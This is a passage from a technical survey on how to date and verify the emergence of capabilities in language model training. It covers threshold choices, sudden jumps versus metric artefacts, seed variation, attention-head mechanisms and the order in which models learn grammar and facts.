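Changing the score used to date a capability can shift the date more than changing the threshold. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. Billa dated each capability to the first of three successive checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answer passed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier in training, when accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. Billa chose accuracy because a model at that earlier point can't yet do the task.

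The earlier date is more useful for studying what starts the learning. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted connected straight lines to a measure of induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. They dated emergence to the first bend, where the rise starts. In an example run, accuracy at the copying task rose slightly later than their other measures, because accuracy improves only once the model ranks the right token first.

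### The implicit curriculum study

Liu and colleagues used emergence points to test their "implicit curriculum hypothesis", that models learn skills in a stable order and learn composite skills after the simpler skills they combine. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a capital city, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. They tested ten models from four families: OLMo 2 (1B, 7B and 13B), Olmo 3 (7B), LLM360's Amber and Crystal (7B each), and Pythia (410M, 1.4B, 2.8B and 12B).

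They ranked the tasks in each model by arrival date, using a threshold of 80% correct, and compared the rankings between models. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Over the 45 pairs of models, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87 despite their different training data.

The composite tasks followed the expected order less consistently. Of 76 relations between composites and their parts, 54 were in the expected order. In 19 weak inversions, the composite appeared before one of its parts, and in three strong inversions, it appeared before both. All three strong inversions involved giving a first letter. One possible reason is that the simple version of this task uses whole sentences ("the cat went up the tree"), while the composites use single words, which may be easier.

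The 54 relations are weaker evidence of a curriculum than they seem. Ties count as following the expected order, and they are common when 91 tasks share about 20 checkpoints. Composite tasks are also harder to get right than their parts, even if combining the parts takes no extra skill. If a model is 85% accurate at forming "-ing" words and 85% accurate at capitalizing words, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. It therefore passes the 80% threshold on each part but not on the composite.

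### Why relative thresholds broke the agreement

The models agreed much less when Liu and colleagues switched to relative thresholds. This comparison leaves out Pythia 2.8B, so it covers 36 pairs.

| Rule | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| 50% of best score | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
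| 80% of best score | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

They explain that a relative threshold depends on how good each model eventually gets. A weak model that never exceeds 10% on a task needs only 8% to reach four fifths of its best, and it may get there early by luck. A strong model that ends at 90% needs 72%. They add that a strong model may never meet the relative criterion, but that can't be right, because any model that scores above zero meets it at its best checkpoint. They suggest that absolute thresholds instead mark when the computation for a task starts to work, perhaps when the model forms a circuit for it.

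The results for individual model pairs fit the first part of this explanation. Switching from one 50% rule to the other lowered the correlation only from 0.918 to 0.702 for OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, which are similar models, but from 0.716 to 0.085 for Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B.

An earlier study also shows that a relative threshold can give similar models a shared order of skills. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. They tested the models on 96 language tests and dated each skill to the step where a model reached 90% of its final accuracy. On the 64 tests where every model eventually beat chance, the dates had an average rank correlation of 0.743. But chance on these tests is 50%, so a model that ends at 55% has a threshold of 49.5%, which it can reach by guessing. Measuring progress from chance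 to the best score, as Chang and Bergen did, avoids this problem.

The absolute thresholds have their own problem, which may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last. If two models fail the same tasks, these ties raise the correlation between their rankings even if they learned the other tasks in unrelated orders. With 91 tasks, 12 shared failures would produce an expected correlation of about 0.34, and 30 would produce 0.69. At least some failures were probably shared, since composites that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout training. Relative thresholds date every task with a score above zero, so they leave far fewer tasks tied for last.

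Lucky scores seem to be a smaller problem. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 10 right at one checkpoint, but about a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once in 20 checkpoints, if the guesses are independent. Requiring three successive passes nearly eliminates these lucky passes, and the mean correlation under that rule was still 0.79. The 50% rule is weaker on these tasks because guessing scores 50% on average.

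The study therefore supports only the claim that different models tend to reach the same level of competence on these tasks in a similar order, not that they start or finish learning them in the same order. The similarity could arise because some tasks are harder than others for every model. Evanson and colleagues point out that a skill that improves from the start and one that begins to improve only after another is complete can cross a threshold at the same step. To strengthen the claim, one could recalculate the correlations using only tasks that both models learned, and compare the order of the dates with the order of the final scores.

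### Predicting a curve from other tasks

Liu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a composite task's learning curve without using its scores. They first gave a model prompts for the task, kept those it answered correctly, and averaged its internal activity at the last token before the answer. This average, called a function vector, represents the task inside the model. They then measured how close the vector was to those of the other tasks. For a held-out task c at training step t, the prediction is:

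â_c(t) = k_cᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y_t

Here y_t lists the other tasks' scores at that step, K holds the similarities between those tasks, k_c holds their similarities to the held-out task, and λ limits how large the weights can get. Only y_t changes during training, so the predicted curve is a fixed weighted sum of the other tasks' curves.

Averaged over 26 composite tasks, the R² between predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across nine models. This R² is the squared correlation, so it can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. The average error in height was between 7 and 20 percentage points, enough to change the date at which many curves cross a threshold. Predicting from simple tasks alone increased this error in every model, by 13.5 points on average. Liu and colleagues conclude that composite curves share something that the curves of their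 parts don't capture.

This method is useful for estimating a task's score curve when nobody has measured it, but it can't predict a new capability before it appears. The prediction for a given step needs the other tasks' scores at that same step. The function vector also requires correct answers to the held-out task, so some checkpoint must already be able to do it.

### Abilities that fade and abilities that never arrive

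A model can lose an ability after first crossing the threshold, and the crossing date doesn't reflect this. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) mentions that Pythia 70M loses its induction ability late in training. Chang, Tu and Bergen measure such losses with a "forgettability" score, which is the sum of all rises in surprisal along a token's fitted curve. If surprisal falls from 15 bits to 4, rises to 7 and then falls to 5, the score is 3 bits, regardless of when the token first passed its threshold.

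Requiring several successive passes filters out brief successes, but the model may still lose the ability later. The requirement is also stricter when checkpoints are farther apart. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps at first and every 2,000 steps late in training, so three passes in a row spanned 200 steps early on and 4,000 steps later. It is better to state the required duration in steps or tokens, and to record separately whether the final checkpoint still passes.

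A capability can't be dated if the model doesn't meet the criterion before training ends. In Billa's experiment, 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size met it. The two exceptions both involved multiplying two-digit numbers. The smallest model never reached 50% in its full run of 100,000 steps. The largest model trained for only 18,000 steps, to save computing time. The models that learned the task needed at least 43,000 steps, so the shorter run is almost no evidence about whether the largest model would have learned it.

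Leaving out runs that never learn a task makes learning look faster than it was. Baherwani and colleagues found that some of their smaller Pythia models never learned to complete a repeated sequence, depending on the seed. If seven of ten runs learn a task, the average date describes only those seven. The median of all ten is still defined, because the other three rank last even without dates.

An ability can also be partly present. All ten of the 410M models that Baherwani and colleagues tested solved their main copying prompt, but only seven solved every copying example in a follow-up test. Even those seven began solving different examples at different points in training. Dating the wider skill therefore requires a range of examples, because a single prompt only shows when a model could solve that prompt.

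### Reporting a range

In the example at the start of this section, the checkpoints show only that A reached 50% between 50 and 100 billion tokens and B between 100 and 200 billion. Baherwani and colleagues use the midpoint between the two checkpoints as the date, which is convenient for averaging over runs but hides how far apart the checkpoints are.

Sampling error widens the range. If each task has 100 questions, A's score of 55% at 100 billion tokens is only one standard error above the 50% threshold. A more careful range runs from the last checkpoint that scores at least two standard errors below the threshold to the first that scores at least two above it. For A, that range is 50 to 200 billion tokens.

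A date range from one run doesn't account for variation between runs. When Billa repeated the training with three seeds, the dates for hard tasks typically differed by 300 to 3,600 steps. The gap can be larger, as with the smallest model on three-digit addition, for which Billa gives step 7,500 in the main results and step 19,500 as the baseline for another experiment.

For the two tasks in the example, a report based on one run and 100 questions per task would look like this:

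| Task | Passed 50% (billions of tokens) | Passed 80% (billions of tokens) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50–200 | After 400, unconfirmed at 800 | 85% |
| B | 100–200 | 100–400 | 95% |

The ranges for 50% overlap, so A's apparent lead at that level is uncertain. B's lead at 80% is secure, because at 400 billion tokens B was clearly above the threshold and A clearly below it. The report should also record the prompt, the scoring rule, the number of runs and whether any ability was later lost. Publishing the score at every checkpoint lets readers apply a different threshold if they need one.

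## Deciding whether a sudden jump is real

A score can sit near zero for most of a training run and then climb to 60% between two checkpoints. The model may have learned something suddenly, or the scoring rule may have turned steady progress into a jump. Averaging can also hide real jumps. The checks below start with the easiest, rescoring existing answers, and end with changing the model's internals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a similar set, and treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it survives changes of score, question subset and prompt, as well as a search for the mechanism.

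### Locating the jump

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) places a jump where a curve f bends upwards most sharply, comparing the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximizes [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If a model scores 10, 12, 15, 60 and 65% at steps 1,000 to 5,000, the formula with Δ = 1,000 returns step 3,000, where the gain per 1,000 steps goes from 3 points to 45. But every curve has a sharpest bend, so the formula returns a step even when nothing unusual happened. We still have to compare the size of the rise with the noise in the score.

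The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how sudden a rise looks. On a chart from 0.3 to 300 billion tokens, a rise between 100 and 200 billion takes up a third of the width if the axis is linear and a tenth if it is logarithmic, so it looks much steeper on the logarithmic axis.

### Testing the metric

The dispute goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made the word "emergence" common. In one of its examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters.

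Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could disguise gradual progress on long answers. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was falling in models whose scores had not yet improved. But they thought the scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require matching a long answer.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made the case against emergence more forcefully. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all L tokens right is:

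exact match ≈ p^L

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens:

| Per-token accuracy | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Each row adds 20 points of per-token accuracy, but exact match gains 3 points, then 14, then 42. A short test exaggerates the effect. At 30% per token, the model gets about one answer in 400 completely right, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

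Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that would need changing, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above zero. They also found that two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two scores, because if most do, most of the claims would involve them anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues said they had not ruled out real emergent abilities.

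The formula also works backwards, as a quick check on a jump between checkpoints. If exact match on five-token answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, the fifth roots, which estimate per-token accuracy, are 50%, 70% and 90%, and the jump disappears. If exact match goes from 3% to 3% to 59%, the roots are 50%, 50% and 90%, and the jump is still there. Measuring per-token accuracy directly is better when the model's outputs are available, because the formula assumes independent errors and real errors are not independent.

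### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied with evidence from checkpoints in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, tested them about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores rose from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), all three models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

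For MMLU and C-Eval, they then replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct choice, which also stayed flat until the same loss. A third measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to make jumps disappear.

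Du and colleagues point out that a falling Brier score doesn't always mean a model is learning the answers. Suppose a model has learned none of the answers and assigns a probability of 0.7 to one of four options at random and 0.1 to each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns only to assign 0.25 to every option, its score improves to 0.75, although it still hasn't learned any of the answers.

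These results show that the choice between continuous and all-or-nothing scores can't fully explain sudden jumps, but they are weaker evidence of a sudden gain in knowledge. Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. On MMLU, the start of that climb may also mark the point where models learn the multiple-choice format, since fill-in versions of the same questions show earlier progress. GSM8K has no answer options, so that explanation doesn't apply to it, but Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, which is an all-or-nothing score.

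A continuous score can also exaggerate a jump. If only two tokens are plausible, and d is the difference between the raw scores the model gives to the right one and the wrong one, then the softmax gives the right one a probability of:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If d rises steadily through −6, −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 at successive checkpoints, the probability rises through 0.002, 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Most of that rise happens in two intervals, even though d grows by the same amount in each. A plot of the log-probability, or of bits per byte, shows early progress that a plot of the probability hides, so it is worth drawing both before calling a rise sudden.

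### Averages that hide jumps

Suppose ten training runs each jump from 0 to 100% on a task in a single step, the first at step 10,000, the second at step 20,000, and so on up to step 100,000. Their average rises steadily by 10 points every 10,000 steps. Ten runs that each improved gradually at that rate would have nearly the same average, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at the individual runs. At step 50,000, five runs in the first group score 100% and five score 0%, while every run in the second group scores 50%.

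The same thing can happen within one run, because a benchmark score averages over questions and the loss averages over every kind of text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta, and that it has either learned a given unit or not. They assume that some units are useful much more often than others, with the k-th most common one needed in a share of cases given by:

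p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If a model learns the units in order of frequency, and each reduces the loss by the same amount where it applies, then the loss after n units is approximately:

L_n ≈ L_∞ + C · n^−α

Here L_∞ is the loss that remains once the model has learned every unit, and C is a constant. The curve is smooth even though the model learns each unit in a sudden jump. If the time needed to learn a unit is inversely proportional to its frequency, then with α = 0.4, learning ten times as many units takes about 25 times as many training steps and removes about 60% of the loss above L_∞.

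Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks. In each one, the model must determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string is odd. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the total loss fell smoothly.

The results on real text are less tidy. When they compared finished Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that predictions of the second kind depend on many units. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a sharp curve counts as one unit and a smooth curve as several. They acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they did not repeat the training runs with different seeds. *Physics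 of Skill Learning* (2025), which also assumes discrete skills, reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, the axis that matters most for checkpoints.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden jumps without deciding in advance which skills to test. They trained a model with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on 5,000 answer tokens every 20 steps. Grouping tokens with similar loss curves separated the digit positions, but it did not separate the tokens that required carrying a one from those that didn't. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens required one.

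They then split each change in loss into parts. Training moves the weights a little at each step, and that movement can be broken down into directions. To a first approximation, the part of the change on example x that comes from movement in direction b is:

(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

They chose directions in which the loss surface curved strongly and added a correction for the curvature. Grouping tokens by these partial curves produced a group in which 97% of the tokens involved a carry. About 36% of the groups had their sharpest change after step 1,000, when the total loss had already levelled off, while none of the groups based on the ordinary loss changed most sharply that late. A model with 40 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, gave similar groups for grammatical patterns.

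The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the method regroups the tokens for every direction and the 97% comes from the best group. The jumps are also in components of the loss, so an ordinary test of the same tokens might show only gradual improvement. Kangaslahti and colleagues add that they used small models because the method needs very frequent checkpoints and heavy computation. For a large model, the practical version of this check is to split a benchmark by skill, ideally before looking at the curves, and plot each part separately.

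### Repeating the run with other seeds

If each model size is trained only once, a jump in performance from one size to the next may be due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with 200 seeds per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs did well, others did badly and few fell in between.

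If a share q of runs succeeds, the average score is:

average = q × (average of successes) + (1 − q) × (average of failures)

Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%. If a larger model raises the share of successful runs from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the median jumps from 5% to 90%. Someone who trained one model of each size could easily see that same jump, even though the chance of success rose by only 20 percentage points. In the experiment, the most common score did jump at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose more gradually. The one abrupt change in that share came at three layers, below which no model succeeded.

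Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens. The results still fell into two groups, so exact-match scoring did not cause the two peaks.

The researchers couldn't afford to train large language models 80 times, so they took a finished one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most of the 80 versions scored near zero because they did not give a valid answer letter. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every version did about as well as guessing or better. At 10%, the distribution of losses on the answers also had two peaks, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). However, guessing scores 25%, so the gap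 between the groups mostly reflects whether a model had relearned the answer format and is little evidence of what it knew.

In one grammar experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most six-layer models scored 100% because they had learned the English rule, and some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently.

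These experiments compare finished models, so they don't show that any single run improved suddenly. Runs could diverge gradually and still end in two groups. Differences between seeds also can't explain a jump along one model's learning curve, because all its checkpoints share a seed. Runs with other seeds show whether the jump is typical of the training recipe and how much its timing varies.

### Finding the mechanism

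The strongest check is to identify what changed inside the model and show that this change produces the ability. Baherwani and colleagues did this for simple tasks in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. They used four prompts, in which the model had to finish a repeated string of numbers, complete a word that had occurred earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people a sentence referred to.

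Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average and failed less often, but the timing varied widely between seeds. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, reports a rise from near zero to about 0.6 for the repeated numbers in one 410M model. It argues that the jump can't be an artefact because probability is continuous. Using a continuous measure does rule out an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, but a probability that looks like zero on a chart could still have grown tenfold before the jump. Plotting the log-probability as well would show any such growth.

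The explanation they tested involves attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a set of weights, its attention pattern, that determines how much it takes from each earlier token. If S is the table of these weights and V holds the information available at each token, the head's output is S × V. The experiment transplanted the patterns:

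1. Find the first checkpoint that gives the right answer, and the checkpoint before it.
2. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record every head's pattern, S′.
3. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing S with S′ in one head at a time, and note how much the probability of the correct token rises.
4. Choose the heads with the largest effects, up to 16, and replace their patterns together.

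The earlier checkpoint kept all its own weights, including those that produce V. With the later attention patterns, it could do the task before it had learned to do so by itself. Replacing more heads generally had a stronger effect. For the repeated numbers, two heads were enough to recover most of the improvement. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model needed to copy, and together they work like an induction head. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that finding the right attention pattern is the bottleneck, and that the model already has most of what it needs to use that pattern.

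They also tested this idea on artificial tasks where they knew the right pattern. A small model had to compute each digit of a 16-digit binary string from three digits of the previous string. The loss on each digit stayed flat and then fell suddenly, and in the case they examined, two heads narrowed their attention to the relevant digits at the same time. When they pushed the heads towards the right digits from the start, the flat periods disappeared. In a harder version with eight relevant digits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help, but learned the task in under 1,000 with it. Adding heads also helped, perhaps because each one is another chance to find the pattern. That would explain why larger models tend to learn such tasks earlier.

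This is good evidence that the jumps reflect a real change in the model, but it comes only from elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion weights. The main results use one prompt per task, so Baherwani and colleagues also compared the important heads across several copying examples in the seven 410M runs that solved them all. The overlap (shared heads divided by all the heads in either set) averaged 0.23, against 0.05 for random sets, but in one run it was only 0.07. This suggests that the mechanism is partly shared across examples, rather than a single one controlling the whole skill.

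The transplant is also a limited test. It brings the ability forward by only one checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps, and doesn't show whether the patterns formed suddenly or gradually within that interval. Heads chosen because they help on one prompt will also help when replaced together on that prompt. In a stricter version, the researcher would choose the heads on some prompts and test them on others, and would also put the earlier patterns into the later checkpoint to see whether the ability disappears.

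### Which claims can both be true

Much of the dispute over whether models learn gradually or suddenly comes from comparing different measurements. Both findings in each pair in this table can be true of the same model or set of runs.

| Gradual | Sudden | Why both can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token accuracy rises steadily | Exact match takes off late | A long answer needs every token to be right |
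| Total loss falls smoothly | The loss on one skill drops at once | The total averages over many skills with different dates |
| The average over seeds climbs slowly | Each run jumps | The runs jump at different times |
| The chance of success grows with model size | Single runs either succeed or fail | Size changes the odds, and the seed helps decide the outcome |
| Log-probability rises steadily | Probability shoots up | The two scales stretch different parts of the same rise |

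A claim that performance rose steadily conflicts with a claim that it jumped if both concern the same run, questions and score, plotted on the same scale. For example, the log-probability of a given set of answers cannot have both risen steadily between steps 20,000 and 40,000 and jumped at step 30,000.

The two-peaked losses found by Zhao and colleagues and the transplanted attention patterns are evidence that some jumps are not artefacts of scoring. The evidence that learning consists of small jumps comes mostly from toy tasks and small models, and is far too limited to show that all learning works this way. A defensible claim about a sudden jump in a large model's benchmark score includes the run, the questions, the score, the two checkpoints and which of these checks the jump has passed.

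## The order in which models learn and forget during pretraining

A new run's learning curves are easier to interpret if we know what earlier runs looked like. Most models researchers have checked learn in roughly the same order, starting with common words, then common word sequences and correct word forms, and later specific facts. The point in training when each is learned varies a great deal, though, and some of the findings below come from a single small model.

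### From word frequency to longer sequences

A model that starts from random weights can improve fastest by learning first that "the" is common and "thesaurus" is rare, and then which words tend to follow which. An n-gram model uses only these statistics. It estimates a word's probability by counting how often the word follows the previous n−1 words. With n = 1 this is the word's frequency, and with n = 5 it uses the previous four words.

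In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen measured how closely language models resemble such counts as they train. They tested 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Most were transformers, the usual design, but some used two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads. Each checkpoint gave a probability to more than 110,000 words in web sentences that none of the models had trained on. The researchers then predicted those probabilities from three simple quantities:

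ln p_model ≈ b_0 + b_1 ln p_1 + b_2 ln p_5 + b_3 s

Here p_1 is the word's frequency, p_5 is its 5-gram probability, and s is how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words, measured with a separate set of word vectors.

Training went through three phases. First b_1 rose steeply and b_3 rose with it, while b_2 stayed at or slightly below zero. Then b_1 fell as b_2 rose. Finally all three began to level off. When the researchers compared the models with n-grams of each length separately, the match with single words peaked first, then the match with pairs, and so on for longer sequences.

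Every model went through the phases in the same order. Among 18 models trained on identical text, using three designs and six seeds, the probabilities of any two correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards. The timing varied more. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 sizes entered them later. Models with batches of about 0.5 million tokens generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, whose batches are four times as large, so they needed less than a quarter of the tokens. Those models also trained on different text, so batch size may not be the only reason. If a new run reaches a phase unusually early or late, that is weak evidence of a fault, and an unusual order would be stronger evidence.

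### What the 98% does not cover

The three predictors together explain the most variance in the models' log-probabilities early in training, when word frequency has its strongest effect. At this peak they explain 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then falls sharply, though never below 50%.

We can infer almost nothing about reasoning from the figure. At the peak, a model does little more than reproduce word frequencies. The test also consists of single words in ordinary sentences, few of which require a calculation or a chain of inference, so a model could become much better at algebra with hardly any effect on the fit. Even a perfect predictor of text would assign probabilities that correlate with n-gram counts, because common phrases are more likely to occur. Michaelov and colleagues note that the fit falls most in the largest Pythia models, as those models start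 to beat smaller ones on standard benchmarks. They suggest that the largest models have begun to use more complex cues, but the unexplained variance doesn't show what those cues are.

Simple statistics also keep some influence until the end of pretraining. Even late checkpoints give common words more probability than 5-gram statistics do, and this bias may help explain some lasting grammar mistakes.

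### Grammar and the errors that remain

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested word forms with just over 30 hand-written pairs, such as "I love books." and "I love book." Averaged over the pairs, Pythia's early preference for the correct form levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, and GPT-2 was similar. OLMo 2 also levelled off, and Olmo 3 did so between 10 and 100 billion tokens. By the end of training, Pythia and Olmo 3 gave the correct forms about 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong ones.

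The researchers conclude that models learn word forms before meanings, but their evidence about meanings is indirect. They measured how similar each word's internal vector was to its vector at the final checkpoint, and dated semantic maturity to the point where this similarity levelled off. The vectors stopped changing at that point, but the model may have learned what the words mean at a different time. In Pythia, the similarity levelled off after 100 billion of 300 billion tokens, and in Olmo 3 at about 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion. Both points are roughly a third of the way through the run, so the date may depend partly on the length of the run and its learning rate schedule.

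Individual pairs were much less regular than the average. For "Smiles indicate happiness", Pythia 410M, 1B and 12B preferred the right word, but 6.9B preferred "happy". The researchers explain this as a dip at medium size, caused by the many web pages that mention "smiles" near "happy". Chance is at least as plausible, since the comparison uses one prompt and one run per size. On one verb prompt, three of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed got the answer wrong.

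All the model families shared one error, preferring "This book is my." to "This book is mine." The word "my" gets a high probability because "This book is my favourite" is good English, and the full stop, which should rule out that continuation, evidently didn't lower the sentence's probability enough.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, looked for such errors systematically. They trained a model with Meta's OPT design on 100 million words from a collection meant to resemble a child's exposure to language more closely than web data does. They tested it on BLiMP's 67 categories of sentence pairs and compared results from the first 30% of checkpoints with those from the last 30%.

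| Early preference | Late preference | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | Grammatical | 34 |
| Ungrammatical | Grammatical | 9 |
| Ungrammatical | Ungrammatical | 24 |
| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 0 |

Their explanation is that, early on, the model behaves roughly like a 2-gram model, and that misleading word pairs can send its learning in the wrong direction. One example is the pair "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large sample of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that looks only at neighbouring words will prefer the second sentence. Only the end of that sentence shows that it is ungrammatical.

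This fits the phases that Michaelov and colleagues found, but it was tested only informally. Manna and colleagues, who already knew the results, judged by hand whether word pairs favoured the wrong sentence. They set aside ten of the 24 lasting errors because the preference was weak or the sentences were poorly matched, and judged that 12 of the other 14 fitted this explanation. They planned to check their judgements with a 2-gram model.

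The count of 24 is also uncertain. One of those categories was no longer an error by the last five checkpoints. The measure adds up perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) over all the sentences in a category, so a few very surprising sentences can decide the result. Suppose that in nine pairs the good sentence has a perplexity of 50 and the bad one 60, and in the tenth pair the good sentence has 1,000 and the bad one 500. The model is right on nine of the ten pairs, but the category counts as an error because the good sentences total 1,450 and the bad ones 1,040.

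Manna and colleagues believe that a critical period ends around step 6,000 of 30,800, and that it locks in both right and wrong preferences. One of their two methods for dating the change supports this, with averages of about 5,500 steps for lasting errors, 7,400 for early successes and 20,400 for late corrections. The other method put all three averages between 6,200 and 7,000, which would leave no difference to explain. Their model also scored lower overall than GPT-2, which trained on far more text. The errors lasted through one short run, and more data might still correct them.

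### The plateau before facts

It is hard to study how models learn facts from real text, because nobody controls how often each fact appears or whether the model could have inferred it. For *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model with sentence patterns it had never seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

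A model that knows how common each birthplace is, but nothing about individuals, can do no better than this loss:

L_0 = −Σ_v q(v) ln q(v)

Here q(v) is the share of people with attribute value v. If there were 200 equally common birthplaces, L_0 would be ln 200, or about 5.3. A loss below L_0 would show that the model had learned something about particular people.

The models quickly reached this baseline and then plateaued. The loss started to fall again as the models gradually learned where each person was born. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The pattern held when the researchers changed the model size, batch size and learning rate, and when they replaced attention with a recurrent design.

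During the plateau, while the score stayed flat, the model was learning to attend to the person's name when it had to fill in an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau. A score stuck at the baseline can therefore mean that the model is still building what it needs to store facts, but it could also mean that the model will never learn them. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

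When the models began to learn about people in the training data, they also began to give false answers about people they had never encountered. They were overconfident in these answers, though less confident than in answers about familiar people. A factual test for checkpoints should therefore include some invented names, so that a rise in confidence is not mistaken for a rise in knowledge.

### Repetition and forgetting

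Training on some people's biographies more often than others' can also help. In one experiment, the chance of drawing the i-th most common person was proportional to i^−α, so α = 0 treats everyone equally and a higher α concentrates the draws on fewer people. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. With 10,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common 1% would supply about a fifth of the biographies.

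Too much repetition made the models overfit to the people who appeared most often in the data. Even with moderate repetition, the models were slow to learn the rarer people after the plateau. Training worked best when the data covered a small group of people at first and everyone equally afterwards. A new run may therefore learn facts earlier than an old one simply because its data repeats some of them more, and the early lead may not last.

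Models also forget facts during pretraining. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts at different stages of OLMo 1B's training and measured how quickly the model forgot them. In the table, a higher number means faster forgetting.

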